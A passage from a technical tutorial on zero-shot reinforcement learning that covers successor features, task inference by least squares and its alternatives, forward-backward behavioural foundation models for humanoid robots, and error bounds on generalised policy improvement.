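All the guarantees so far concern users whose preferences fit a weighted sum. Suppose junction 2 has another exit, with 3 units of A and 8 of B. This exit is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other outcome is at least as good on both goods, because the mixed exit has less B and the outcome with 10 units of B has no A. A user who needs at least 3 units of A and then wants as much B as possible would choose it.

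Yet no fixed weights make the agent choose the new exit. If the weight on A is w and the weight on B is 1 − w, the new exit is worth 8 − 5w. It beats the mixed exit, worth 7, only if w is below 0.2, and it beats 10 units of B, worth 10 − 10w, only if w is above 0.4. At 0.3, where the other two tie at 7, it is worth 6.5. Negative weights do not help, because the point (3, 8) lies inside the shape spanned by the other outcomes and a weighted sum is always highest on the edge. An operator who slowly raises the weight on A from 0 will see the agent jump from collecting no A to collecting 7 units.

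Choosing between policies at random can fill the gap on average. An agent that follows the mixed policy on 43% of its trips and the B policy on the rest averages 3 units of A and 8.7 of B, which is better than the new exit. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that if policies can be random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other beats on all objectives at once. But this is of little use to the person who sets the weights. At a weight of 0.3 on A, the B policy, the mixed policy and every random mixture of the two all score 7, so the weights do not determine which one the agent follows. The agent also brings back no A on 57% of its trips, so it does not suit a user who needs 3 units every time.

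*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives users who care only about averages a more direct way to command the agent. The method computes the set of all average feature totals that a policy can achieve. The user names a target in that set, such as 3 units of A and 8.7 of B, and the agent works out a randomised policy that meets it, adjusting the remaining target after every step. The method requires an accurate model of the environment, and an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore used approximations, and only in small environments.

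A player that changes the weights can reach the new exit without randomness. With the original two junctions and the A and B policies, it sends (−1, −1) at junction 1, so the agent goes on. At junction 2 it sends (0.1, 0.9), which makes the new exit worth 7.5, compared with 7.2 for 8 units of B and 7 for the mixed exit. The theorem on rewards that are not weighted sums applies here, since it requires the best action in each state to be optimal under some fixed weights. Going on is optimal under equal weights, and the new exit is optimal at junction 2 under (0.1, 0.9), although no single set of weights leads to both.

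The same theorem covers the grid task in which the agent must collect every item of one kind before touching the other. OKB chose its base policies without reference to that task, and only the player had to learn something new. The deep Q-network's failure on the task may reflect too little training, which weakens it as evidence for the method. In a similar task, Alver and Precup used such a network's final performance as their reference for the best achievable result. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) applies the approach to features learned from data without rewards. Its zero-shot agent runs one option for the whole task, while a trained player combines several options into behaviour that no single list of weights produces.

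Changing weights have limits too. Suppose the exit with 3 units of A and 8 of B is at junction 1 instead of junction 2. While the agent knows only the A and B policies, the weights (1, 1) select this exit, because it is worth 11 and nothing else appears to be worth more than 10. Once the agent also learns the mixed policy, going on is worth 14, and the player can no longer select the exit with any weights, even though the set of base policies is better. Alegre and colleagues prove by counterexample that some tasks remain out of reach even when the keyboard has a full convex coverage set. Their example also requires the agent to choose an action whose predicted features no weights can rank first.

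## Turning a new task into weights

*Task inference* turns a request for new behaviour into weights. The person making the request may have a formula that scores situations, a pose for a robot to reach or a recorded movement for it to copy, but rarely thinks in weights. Behavioural foundation models depend on task inference because they learn their features from data, and nobody could set weights on those features by hand.

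### Fitting weights to a reward

The usual method is least squares. The user supplies a sample of states with a reward r for each, and least squares finds the weights w that minimize the average of (r − φ·w)². The weighted sum of the features, φ·w, is called the *fitted reward*. With a single feature, the best weight is the sum of φ × r over the sample divided by the sum of φ². The agent then follows its policy for the fitted weights.

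Touati and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee this works. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the fit recovers the right weights. If the agent also has an optimal policy for every choice of weights, it behaves optimally. The first condition is called the span condition, because the *span* of the features is the set of all their weighted sums. Most rewards that people write don't meet it exactly, and the fit then depends on which states are in the sample.

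Suppose a robot works in a corridor and has one feature, its position in metres east of a door. The charger is at −1, a desk at 1 and the top of a staircase at 2. The battery is low, so the user assigns a reward of 10 to the charger, 1 to the desk and 0 to the stairs. The robot has spent most of its time at the desk, so 96 of the 100 sampled states are there.

| Place | Position | Samples | User's reward | Fitted reward, w = 0.72 | Fitted reward, w = −1 |
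|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | −1 | 2 | 10 | −0.72 | 1 |
| Desk | 1 | 96 | 1 | 0.72 | −1 |
| Stairs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.43 | −2 |

The least-squares weight is (96 − 20 + 0) / (96 + 2 + 8) = 0.72. Under this weight the stairs have the highest fitted reward and the charger the lowest, so the robot heads for the stairs. A weight of −1 would rank all three places correctly and send the robot to the charger, but its total squared error is 554, compared with 242 for the least-squares weight. Most of the difference comes from the 96 desk samples. If each place had appeared equally often in the data, the fitted weight would have been −1.5, and the robot would have gone to the charger.

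A poor fit can also be harmless. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of positions on which the agent can move left or right, with two features, the cosine and sine of the position's angle. Suppose there are 12 positions, equally common in the sample, and the user gives a reward of 1 at one of them, the goal, and 0 elsewhere. The fitted reward is only 0.17 at the goal, but it falls to 0.14 at the two neighbouring positions and keeps falling to −0.17 on the far side, so the agent takes the shortest route to the goal. The span condition is sufficient for optimal behaviour, but this example shows that it is not necessary. In both examples, the order of the fitted rewards matters more than their size.

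### Learning features without rewards

A behavioural foundation model needs features that will suit rewards not yet specified. One approach starts from the *successor measure*. Dayan recorded a policy's expected discounted visits to each separate state, and the successor measure extends this to regions of a continuous space. Summing rewards weighted by these visits still gives the action value, so the successor measure is enough to evaluate the policy under any reward. But it is far too large to store as a table, and every policy has its own.

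*Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, compress it into two learned functions:

visits to s′ after action a in state s ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The list of numbers z identifies the policy. The forward function F describes where an action leads under that policy, and the backward function B describes a destination. The last factor, ρ(s′), is the share of the training data that s′ makes up. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over destinations gives

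Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·(the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data)

The agent then turns a reward into a policy by averaging r × B over a sample of states and using the result as z. In every state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

Suppose the corridor robot's data contains the charger, desk and stairs equally often, and training has produced B = (3, 0) for the charger and B = (0, 1.5) for both the desk and the stairs. With the user's rewards of 10, 1 and 0, z is (10, 0.5). In this example, F counts discounted visits, first to the charger and then to the other two places combined. If F is (8, 2) for going west and (1, 9) for going east, the values are 81 and 14.5, so the robot goes west to the charger. Compressing each place to two numbers has made the desk and the stairs indistinguishable, so the robot values both at 0.5, the average of their rewards.

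Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random z and a transition from one state to the next. It adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits from the first state match the arrival in the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there. It also adjusts the policy for z towards actions with a high F·z. Touati and colleagues point out that the trivial solution of setting every feature to zero satisfies the Bellman equation for successor features but not the forward-backward equation, because it would predict that the agent never visits any state.

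Averaging r × B is closely related to least squares, as Touati and colleagues' equations show. F holds the successor features of a rescaled version of B, and a least-squares fit of the reward to those rescaled features on the same data gives exactly this average. Common states can therefore outweigh important ones here too.

Because the average is linear in the reward, a weighted sum of two rewards gives the same weighted sum of their vectors, z₁ and z₂. A user can therefore combine whole rewards, such as "raise the arms" and "walk backwards", without knowing what any single feature stands for.

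### The first broad test

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features built on ten other learned or random features. They used 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The agents trained on data collected by exploration programs, with three datasets per environment and ten runs per setting. The agents then received 10,000 states labelled with the task's reward or, in the maze, just the goal's location. The baseline was TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that trained on the same data with the task's reward.

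Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on one of the datasets. The second-best method, at 74%, used features that change slowly as the agent moves, such as the sine and cosine on the ring. These were the only two methods that did well throughout.

The failures in the maze show that features can describe the state accurately and still be poor for specifying tasks. Several methods learn features that describe the state well, and in a maze the agent's coordinates x and y describe it perfectly. But a weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction, so no weights can express "go to this spot in the middle".

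The environments were small and had no random outcomes. The 10,000 labels take very little effort to produce if the reward is a formula that a computer can apply to stored states, but a great deal if a person has to judge each one.

### Humanoid control

A humanoid body can move in many ways, most of them useless. FB-CPR (Tirinzoni et al., 2025) trains forward-backward representations on a simulated human figure. Like AMOR's learned player, its policies receive more reward when a discriminator can't easily distinguish their movements from recorded human ones.

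Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested five released versions of FB-CPR on 45 movement tasks, on a scale where 1 is an expert's score. Ordinary least squares averaged 0.50, and a weighted method averaged 0.61. The weighted method multiplies each sample's contribution by e^(10r), where r is the reward, so a state with a reward of 1 counts about 150 times as much as a state with a reward of 0.5. On 50 target poses, least squares on a reward for being near the pose succeeded 14% of the time, while setting z directly to B of the target pose succeeded 50% of the time. Each comparison used the same networks, so the differences came entirely from how the request was turned into a vector.

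Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 motorised joints. They trained it in simulation with 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long, and made three main changes to help it transfer:

- The policy receives only what the real robot can sense, along with a short history, while the networks that evaluate it during training also receive the full state of the simulation.
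- The simulation varies masses, friction and sensor noise, and pushes the robot.
- Extra penalties discourage movements that could damage the hardware, such as driving a joint to its limit.

The operator can give the robot a reward, a pose or a motion to follow. For a pose, z is B evaluated at that pose. For a motion, the system sums B over the next few frames and updates z as the motion goes on.

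In simulation, Li and colleagues compared this system with an idealised one that always had full information and trained without the variations. It was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute the last gap partly to rewards that are zero in most states, and suspect that inferring the task from a small random sample of varied training data also hurts performance. For one reward, apparently a command to stand still, a few repetitions of the inference gave very poor behaviour.

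On the real robot, a single model followed dances and walking styles, moved between poses, and performed tasks specified by rewards for walking speed, wrist height, and sitting or crouching. Adding the reward for raised arms to one for walking backwards made the robot do both at once. These demonstrations came without success rates, so they show that summed rewards can work on hardware but not how often they do.

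The same arm-raising reward also produced several different movements, depending on which states went into the sample. Li and colleagues present this as a source of diversity, but an operator might see it as a problem, since repeating a command could change what the robot does.

### The cost of a misfitted reward

Tu and colleagues also proved a bound on how much an agent can lose by acting on a fitted reward. Suppose one policy is optimal for the user's reward and another is optimal for the fitted one. The loss is the difference between their returns under the user's reward, and

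loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

ΔM is the discounted number of visits to each state under the policy for the fitted reward, minus the same count under the policy for the user's reward. ‖ΔM‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all states, for the starting state that makes the sum largest. Δr is the fitted reward minus the user's reward, and ‖Δr‖∞ is its largest absolute value at any state.

The proof takes two steps. For a given starting state, the loss equals −Σ ΔM × r. Replacing r with the fitted reward minus Δr gives

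loss = Σ ΔM × Δr − Σ ΔM × (fitted reward)

The last sum is the advantage, under the fitted reward, of the policy that is optimal for that reward, so it can't be negative. The loss is therefore at most the first sum, which can't exceed the total change in visits times the largest error.

Suppose every place in the corridor is one step from every other and γ is 0.9, so that going somewhere and staying there amounts to 10 discounted visits. The robot goes to the stairs instead of the charger, which adds 10 discounted visits to the stairs and removes 10 from the charger, a total change of 20. The largest error in the fitted reward is 10.72, at the charger, so the bound is 20 × 10.72, or about 214. The actual loss is 100.

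The bound is zero if the fitted reward is exact, but also if the two policies visit the same places despite errors in the reward, as on the ring. Least squares pursues only the first of these. The remedy that Tu and colleagues propose, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), aims at both. It divides the sampled states into a high-reward group and the rest, starts from the least-squares weights and then reduces

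log Σ_high e^(−φ·w) + log Σ_rest e^(φ·w) + λ × (average squared change in the fitted reward)

The first term falls when the lowest fitted rewards in the high group rise, and the second falls when the highest fitted rewards among the other states drop. The third keeps the result close to the least-squares fit, with a strength set by λ. If the charger is the high-reward group in the corridor, the first two terms lower the weight. Ignoring some rescaling in the published method, the weight becomes negative once λ is below about 1.3, so the robot goes to the charger.

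The team tested BLS on three benchmarks. OGBench has mazes and object-handling tasks with a reward only at the goal. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) has simpler simulated bodies and more continuous rewards, and HumEnv has the 45 humanoid tasks.

| Benchmark and measure | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench from body and object readings, success rate | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| OGBench from camera images, success rate | 30.9% | 34.4% |
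| DMC, average return | 563 | 619 |
| HumEnv, share of expert's return | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The OGBench figures are averages over five kinds of learned features, and the DMC figures over four. BLS improved 18 of the 20 DMC tasks and 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks, and fitting took under 1.5 seconds. On HumEnv, the older weighted method already achieved much of BLS's gain over least squares, scoring 0.61. Starting BLS from that method's solution raised the score to 0.70. Most results come from three runs. On OGBench, the team set λ separately for each kind of feature, with values from 0.3 to 20, so some of the gain there may reflect tuning.

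Adding features is no substitute for better inference, because it widens the span but also makes the fit more prone to error. In a maze task with the same number of labelled states, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features but only 9% with 500. BLS succeeded between 79% and 88% of the time across the feature counts tested.

BLS has two drawbacks. It assumes that rewards with a similar order lead to similar visits, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge is an observation and not a theorem. Also, the BLS weights for a sum of two rewards are generally not the sum of their separate weights, so the user has to add the rewards first and run the fit again.

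Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) propose a different correction, ZOL, in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*. For any z, ZOL uses F and B to estimate the ratio of how often the policy would visit each stored state to how often that state appears in the data. It uses these ratios to estimate the policy's return from the labelled data, then adjusts z to increase that estimate. In the corridor, a policy that heads for the stairs would get a low estimate, because the user's reward there is 0.

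Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods. In Tu and colleagues' OGBench comparison, however, ZOL averaged 40.2%, compared with 40.8% for least squares. ZOL raised success from 8% to 34% on one object-handling task but lowered it from 70% to 52% in one maze.

The best system averaged only 45.3% on OGBench. It solved a medium-sized maze 83% of the time but a two-cube task only 2%.

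### Features learned by prediction

The 45.3% came from BLS with the features from *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025). The agent in that paper learns by predicting its own features of the states each policy will visit later. It has two separate sets of features. One describes the current state in enough detail to control the body, and the other defines the rewards a user can ask for. For a robot in a building, the first might cover joint positions and the second the layout of the rooms.

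The team tested TD-JEPA on 65 tasks and found that it matched or beat the best earlier methods, especially when it worked from camera images. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that such rankings depend on how the weights are inferred. On OGBench, forward-backward representations scored 40.8% with least squares, compared with 32.6% for TD-JEPA. With BLS, forward-backward representations scored 44.8% and TD-JEPA scored 45.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

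In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method that predicts the features of the next few states from the actions taken and does not depend on any policy. By itself it worked badly, because the features of different states grew increasingly alike during training. In the extreme case where two features are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the same task, and the agent effectively has one feature fewer. They added a penalty that keeps the features distinct, and the method then matched or beat more complicated ones. It also kept working on data with poor coverage, where earlier methods did badly.

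Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove in *SUAF* that when the policy is fixed and only a few features are allowed, the best ones to keep, both on average and in the worst case, are those that together capture most of the current action's effect on later visits.

### Inferring the task by acting

All these methods need labelled states before the agent starts. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent collect the labels itself. It acts, receives a reward at each step and updates a least-squares estimate of the weights. It also tracks how uncertain the estimate is, and follows the policy that would earn the most if the true weights were as favourable as the evidence allows. The score of a policy with successor features ψ is

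ψ·(estimated weights) + β × (uncertainty about the return in the direction of ψ)

where β sets the degree of optimism. Suppose an agent has seen feature 1 a hundred times, always with a reward of 1, and has never seen feature 2. One policy would collect 10 units of feature 1 and another 10 units of feature 2. With β = 2 and a standard starting uncertainty, the first policy scores 11.9 and the second 20, so the agent tries the second. If a hundred steps there bring no reward, its score falls to about 2 and the agent goes back to the first.

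Rupf and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over n episodes grows roughly in proportion to d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward within their span, apart from random noise. It covers a version of the method that changes policy only between episodes. In simulation, the full method needed only a handful of episodes to identify a task.

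This spares the user from labelling thousands of stored states, but the agent has to try behaviours that may turn out badly, which matters more on a real robot than in a simulation. Practice doesn't always help. In Tu and colleagues' tests on OGBench, two other methods that adjusted z over 20 practice episodes averaged 20.8% and 27.7%, while least squares averaged 28.7% with no practice. They did not test the optimistic method. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues used it in a grid world in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They found that it adapted to new rewards in a familiar environment, but that the underlying model collapsed when trained across several environments.

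### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some goals concern the whole pattern of behaviour, such as having a guard robot patrol two corridors equally often and unpredictably. If the left corridor has the higher reward, the robot always goes left. If the rewards are equal, every policy scores equally well, as random mixtures of two policies did at a corner weight, so no choice of weights makes the even split the only best policy.

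In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) use a similar example, with one state and two actions, to show that an ordinary forward-backward agent may have no suitable policy, because its policies can all be deterministic. They add an entropy bonus during training so that the agent also learns policies that act partly at random. The length of z controls how random the policy is, from choosing actions uniformly at length 0 to being almost deterministic close to length 1.

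Such an objective has no reward to fit by least squares, so the agent searches for a vector. It draws 1,024 candidates, predicts which states and actions each would lead to, and keeps the one that scores best on the user's objective. With unlimited features and exact training, some vector comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for any differentiable function of the visits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find it.

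In a simple two-dimensional environment, Bagatella and colleagues compared the soft and ordinary versions on seven objectives. Both scored 0.99 on an ordinary reward. For exploring as evenly as possible, the soft version scored 0.90 and the ordinary one 0.37. On average, the soft version scored 0.89 and the ordinary one 0.68. These results relied on an additional network trained to predict visits, and with estimates from F and B alone, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.54. Accurate prediction of visits therefore mattered about as much as the richer set of policies.

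### Features without names

In the commute example, anyone can understand the weights of −1.5 on distance and 1 on coffee. But the weights in the learned keyboard and the entries of a behavioural foundation model's vector apply to features without labels.

Labelling the individual weights afterwards is difficult because their values are partly arbitrary. Suppose one training run produces features a and b, and another produces a′ = 0.6a + 0.8b and b′ = 0.8a − 0.6b. Both pairs have the same span. The reward a′ has weights (0.6, 0.8) in the first run and (1, 0) in the second, although the request and the resulting behaviour are the same. In a forward-backward model, rotating F and B together leaves every prediction F·B unchanged, so the predictions do not determine a unique set of axes. An operator therefore has no reason to expect that raising one number in z will produce a single recognisable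 change.

Li and colleagues nevertheless call BFM-Zero's vectors interpretable. Their evidence is that similar movements have nearby vectors, and that a vector halfway between those of two movements produces a sensible intermediate movement. This helps an operator who wants a movement between two known ones, but the operator can't use it to predict what an unfamiliar vector will make the robot do.

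If the user combines named rewards, such as raised arms with a weight of 1 and walking backwards with a weight of 0.5, those weights remain readable. But the agent acts on the fitted vector, which can be a bad fit even when the request is clear. The corridor robot's user asked for the charger in plain terms and got a vector that rewarded going east. Computing the fitted reward for some familiar states and ranking them before the agent moves can catch this kind of error, but only if someone thinks to include the relevant states. In the corridor, the stairs would rank highest.

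A designer can also restrict what the features describe. Touati and colleagues note that an earlier forward-backward agent gave F camera images but gave B only the agent's x and y position. Such an agent can represent any reward that depends only on position, such as a reward for being at a spot in the middle of a room, and a person can inspect the fitted reward by drawing it as a map. But the user can't ask for anything that depends on speed or posture.

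## Errors in prediction, changed environments and hidden information

Even when the weights express a request exactly, the agent still acts on learned predictions of how much reward its policies will earn. The agent at the two junctions had perfect predictions and lost reward only because it lacked a policy. In practice, predictions contain errors, the environment may have changed since training, and sensors can miss part of the situation.

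### How far GPI can fall short

Kim, Park and Kim, in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give Barreto and colleagues' limit on the loss in this form:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

The shortfall is the gap between the best possible return and the return from GPI. φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list at any step, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features. The distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy. The last term, ε, is the largest error in any base policy's predicted value under the new weights.

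If γ is 0.95, the factor in front is 40. With φ_max = 1, a distance of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 40 × 0.15 = 6. For weights of length 1, the return can't exceed 20, so a loss of 6 is considerable. At a distance of 0.5 the bound is 22, which gives no information if rewards are never negative, because no agent can then lose more than 20.

The distance term comes from comparing the stored policy, which was best under the old weights, with the best policy for the new weights. Moving the weights by 0.1 changes the reward at any step by at most 0.1, and so changes any policy's return by at most 2. The move can therefore raise the return of the new best policy by at most 2 and lower that of the stored policy by at most 2, which leaves a gap of at most 4 between them. GPI with exact predictions does at least as well as the stored policy, so it also falls short of the best policy by at most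 4.

Small errors in predicted value can greatly reduce the return because the agent can repeat the same mistake at every step. Suppose that at each step it chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives 0.9. Its base policy always takes A, for a return of 20. Taking B once and then returning to A gives 19.9. If the prediction for A is slightly more than 0.05 too low and the one for B is equally too high, B looks better. The agent then takes B every time and gets a return of 18. Errors of about 0.05 have reduced the return by 2, which is the largest loss possible under the bound (40 × 0.05).

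The distance term often greatly overestimates the loss. At the two junctions, the equal weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 away from the nearest trained weights. The same argument applied to whole trips gives a bound of about 14 on the loss, but the actual loss was 2. Distance also depends on scale. The weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) lead to the same behaviour but are 1 apart, so the operator should rescale the trained weights to be as close as possible to the new ones before measuring.

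Di Ventura and colleagues extend the bound to rewards that the features don't fit exactly:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + largest misfit in the reward) + (length of w) × (largest error in ψ)

With γ = 0.95, a fitted reward that is off by 0.1 in one place can add 4 to the bound. The last term should also be multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), as in the original bound. Without this factor, the bound would be only about 0.05 in the example with actions A and B, where the agent loses 2.

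A universal network can produce a policy for the new weights themselves, which removes the distance term, but it may have larger errors in ψ. Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in a four-room grid small enough to compute every error exactly. The methods they compared had similar total errors from different sources.

### Large weights and noisy predictions

The length of w appears in the last term because the agent multiplies each successor feature, and any error in it, by a weight. Scaling up all the weights together does no harm, but a large weight on one badly predicted feature is dangerous. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot sets a weight of 1 on parcels and −100 on broken vases. If the predicted number of broken vases is off by 0.02, the predicted value is off by 2, the value of two parcels. The robot may then avoid a safe route, or take a risky one for a single parcel.

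GPI also adds its own bias, because it keeps the highest prediction for each action under any base policy, and the highest of several noisy predictions tends to be too high. Suppose one action is worth 5 and the agent predicts this correctly. Another is worth 4.5 under every base policy, but each prediction for it is equally likely to be 5.5 or 3.5. With one base policy, the agent takes the worse action half the time. With four base policies and independent errors, it does so 94% of the time, because a single prediction of 5.5 is enough to make the worse action look better.

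Errors within one network tend to be similar, which weakens the effect, but adding a base policy can still do harm. The distance in the bound depends on the nearest policy, while ε depends on the policy with the worst predictions, so an extra policy can reduce the distance and increase ε. This would explain why an extra policy sometimes made Borsa and colleagues' agent perform worse.

### Constrained GPI

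Kim and colleagues use the well-practised training tasks to check predictions for a new one. The optimal value under new weights is at least the value of any stored policy under those weights, which gives a lower limit. For an upper limit, they write the new weights as a sum of multiples of the training weights. On each training task, any policy's return lies between the worst possible return and that of the best policy for the task. Taking the best policy's return where the multiple is positive and the worst possible return where it is negative, then adding up the scaled returns, gives a value that the optimum can't exceed.

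At junction 1 with equal weights, either base policy would earn 4 by going on, so 4 is the lower limit on the value of that action. The upper limit is half of 8 units of A plus half of 8 units of B, or 8. The true value is 7. Constrained GPI would lower a universal network's prediction of 12 to 8 and raise a prediction of 3 to 4. The agent then chooses the action with the highest corrected value. The correction needs no retraining, so it also works on existing networks.

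Kim and colleagues tested the method in an 11-by-11 grid with 20 objects of two or four kinds. They trained eight universal networks on tasks that each rewarded one kind, then tested them on every combination of rewards of 1 and −1. With two kinds of object, the lower limit raised 24% of the highest predicted values and the upper limit reduced 43%, so the networks' predictions were often outside the possible range. The limits changed the chosen action 22% of the time and clearly improved the scores. With four kinds, they changed the action 21% of the time.

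The team also trained agents to find objects in the left half of a three-dimensional room and tested them on the right half, or trained them on nearby goals and tested them on distant ones. Constrained GPI did better than ordinary GPI in both cases, but performance on distant goals remained much worse.

Constrained GPI corrects a network's predictions for new policies. If the agent uses only the stored policies, constrained GPI makes the same choices as ordinary GPI, so it does not remove noise from the predictions for those policies. The limits also depend on those predictions being accurate, and Kim and colleagues ignored the error terms in practice. They suggest training several networks and estimating the errors from their disagreement. A negative multiple of a training task makes the upper limit depend on the worst possible return, which they calculate by assuming the lowest reward at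 every step. If the lowest reward is −1 and γ is 0.95, this return is −20, and the upper limit may then be too high to correct anything.

### When the dynamics change

A change in the dynamics can call for different behaviour even if the reward weights stay the same. On a dry floor, a robot can take the short route beside a staircase, but on a slippery one it should go round. Successor features learned on the dry floor still favour the short route.

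Nikulski and colleagues handle changes in the environment when the new dynamics are a mixture of known ones. Suppose a robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.65 in one environment and 0.95 in another, and otherwise slips to either side. An environment where this probability is 0.8 is an equal mixture of the two, so its dynamics weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The agent multiplies its stored predictions by these weights as well as by the reward weights. No choice of dynamics weights would represent a corridor blocked by a fallen shelf, since that change is not a mixture of the two environments.

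Their guarantee extends the GPI bound:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max × (‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖κ_max/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

The double bars denote length. z is the list of reward weights for a stored task, and κ is an upper bound on the difference between that task's next-state probabilities and the new ones, summed over all next states. The first part uses whichever stored task makes it smallest. κ_max is the largest κ among all stored tasks, and ρ is the largest prediction error.

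The term with κ_max arises because, when the agent evaluates a stored policy, it applies the new dynamics only to the first step and the stored task's dynamics to every later step. One stored task with very different dynamics can therefore cause GPI to select a poor action, even if another stored task matches the new environment perfectly.

If all the dynamics match, the result is the ordinary GPI bound, but the bound is very weak when they differ. With γ = 0.95, lengths of 1, one stored task with the right reward weights, and no prediction error, the bound is 16,000 × κ, which is below 20 only if κ is less than 0.00125. In the slipping example, moving from a probability of 0.95 to 0.8 already changes the next-state probabilities by 0.3 in total.

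The experiments are more encouraging, though small. The agent crosses a 3-by-4 grid to reach an exit with a reward of 1 while avoiding one with a reward of −1, and it receives a small penalty for each step. Nikulski and colleagues trained it on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty, then tested it on 620 combinations within the same range. The average error in its predicted values was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for a universal network trained the same way but given no description of the dynamics. The universal network's errors were smallest when the probability of moving as intended was slightly below 0.8, near the average of its training environments.

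Large value errors did not always lead to bad decisions. A version trained with only one step penalty had the largest average error, 0.263, but chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, more often than the universal network and only slightly less often than the full method. In all these tests, the agent received the correct reward and dynamics weights, and the amount of slipping stayed within the range used in training.

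### What the agent cannot see

Often nobody can tell the agent how its environment has changed, and its sensors may not show it either. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which missing information harms a forward-backward agent. If the forward function receives incomplete observations, the agent mispredicts where its actions lead. If the backward function receives them, the agent infers the wrong task from the labelled examples. For the corridor robot, a faulty position sensor during operation would cause the first problem. If the sensor had confused the charger with the desk in the stored data, the robot could infer the wrong task before it moved.

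Jeen and colleagues tested a simulated walker, cheetah and four-legged robot. They either added random noise to the observations or replaced an observation with zeros 20% of the time. In five of the six cases, an ordinary forward-backward agent scored less than half as much as one that trained and acted with full information.

They then gave the agent a memory in the form of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that keeps a running summary of recent observations and actions. The forward function, the backward function and the policy each had a separate memory covering 32 steps. Memory improved the results in every environment, and the four-legged robot scored almost as high as with full information. Supplying the last four observations and actions instead worked about as well for the walker, but the cheetah did worse than with no memory.

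Memory can also help with hidden changes in dynamics, because how a body responds to recent actions gives clues about its weight. Jeen and colleagues trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at the usual values and at double those values. Without memory, the agent matched the fully informed agent in two of three environments at the usual values, but did worse in all three at double. The agent with memory did about as well as the other methods or better in every test. At double the usual values, it slightly beat the fully informed agent in two environments, probably because that agent had learned from poorer data.

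Two newer kinds of memory network did worse than the GRU, and training collapsed when both the forward and backward functions used them. The training data came from a program designed to explore widely, and Jeen and colleagues expect more trouble with the narrow data that real robots usually provide.

### Actions missing from the data

An agent that learns from recorded data must sometimes predict the result of an action that nobody recorded. Suppose a robot's data contains only slow turns. The network still produces a value for a fast turn, and if that value is too high, the policy will choose the fast turn. Training then uses the inflated value to update the prediction for the previous state, so the error spreads. An agent that could try that turn would discover the mistake, but recorded data can't correct it.

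*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports clear signs of such errors in forward-backward agents. The product of F and B should estimate how often the agent will visit a state, so it should never be negative. In two walking tasks, many of the learned values were negative and others were enormous. An earlier correction, which reduces the values of unrecorded actions, only partly fixed the problem.

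BREEZE estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions only, giving most weight to the best of them. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, favouring those with high predicted values. When the agent acts, the policy proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest predicted value.

BREEZE's advantage was largest when data was scarce. With full datasets from one exploration program, it scored 693 on walking tasks, compared with 661 for an ordinary forward-backward agent. With a random sample of 100,000 transitions from the same data, the scores were 525 and 264. BREEZE did best on 11 of the 12 small datasets, each of which paired a data source with a body.

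Only part of this gain comes from handling missing actions. Zheng and colleagues also used larger changes to the networks and a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. Replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy reduced the four-legged robot's score on one full dataset from 725 to 530. Diffusion also makes each decision slower. The reported scores come from the best point in training, which an operator could identify only by testing the agent on the tasks in advance.

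### Checks before trying a new command

Several of these errors leave signs that an operator can look for before relying on untried weights. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Rescale the trained weights and measure their distance from the new ones. Look especially for a weight whose sign is new. Kim and colleagues warn that a network trained to approach goals may predict badly when the agent has to stay away from them.
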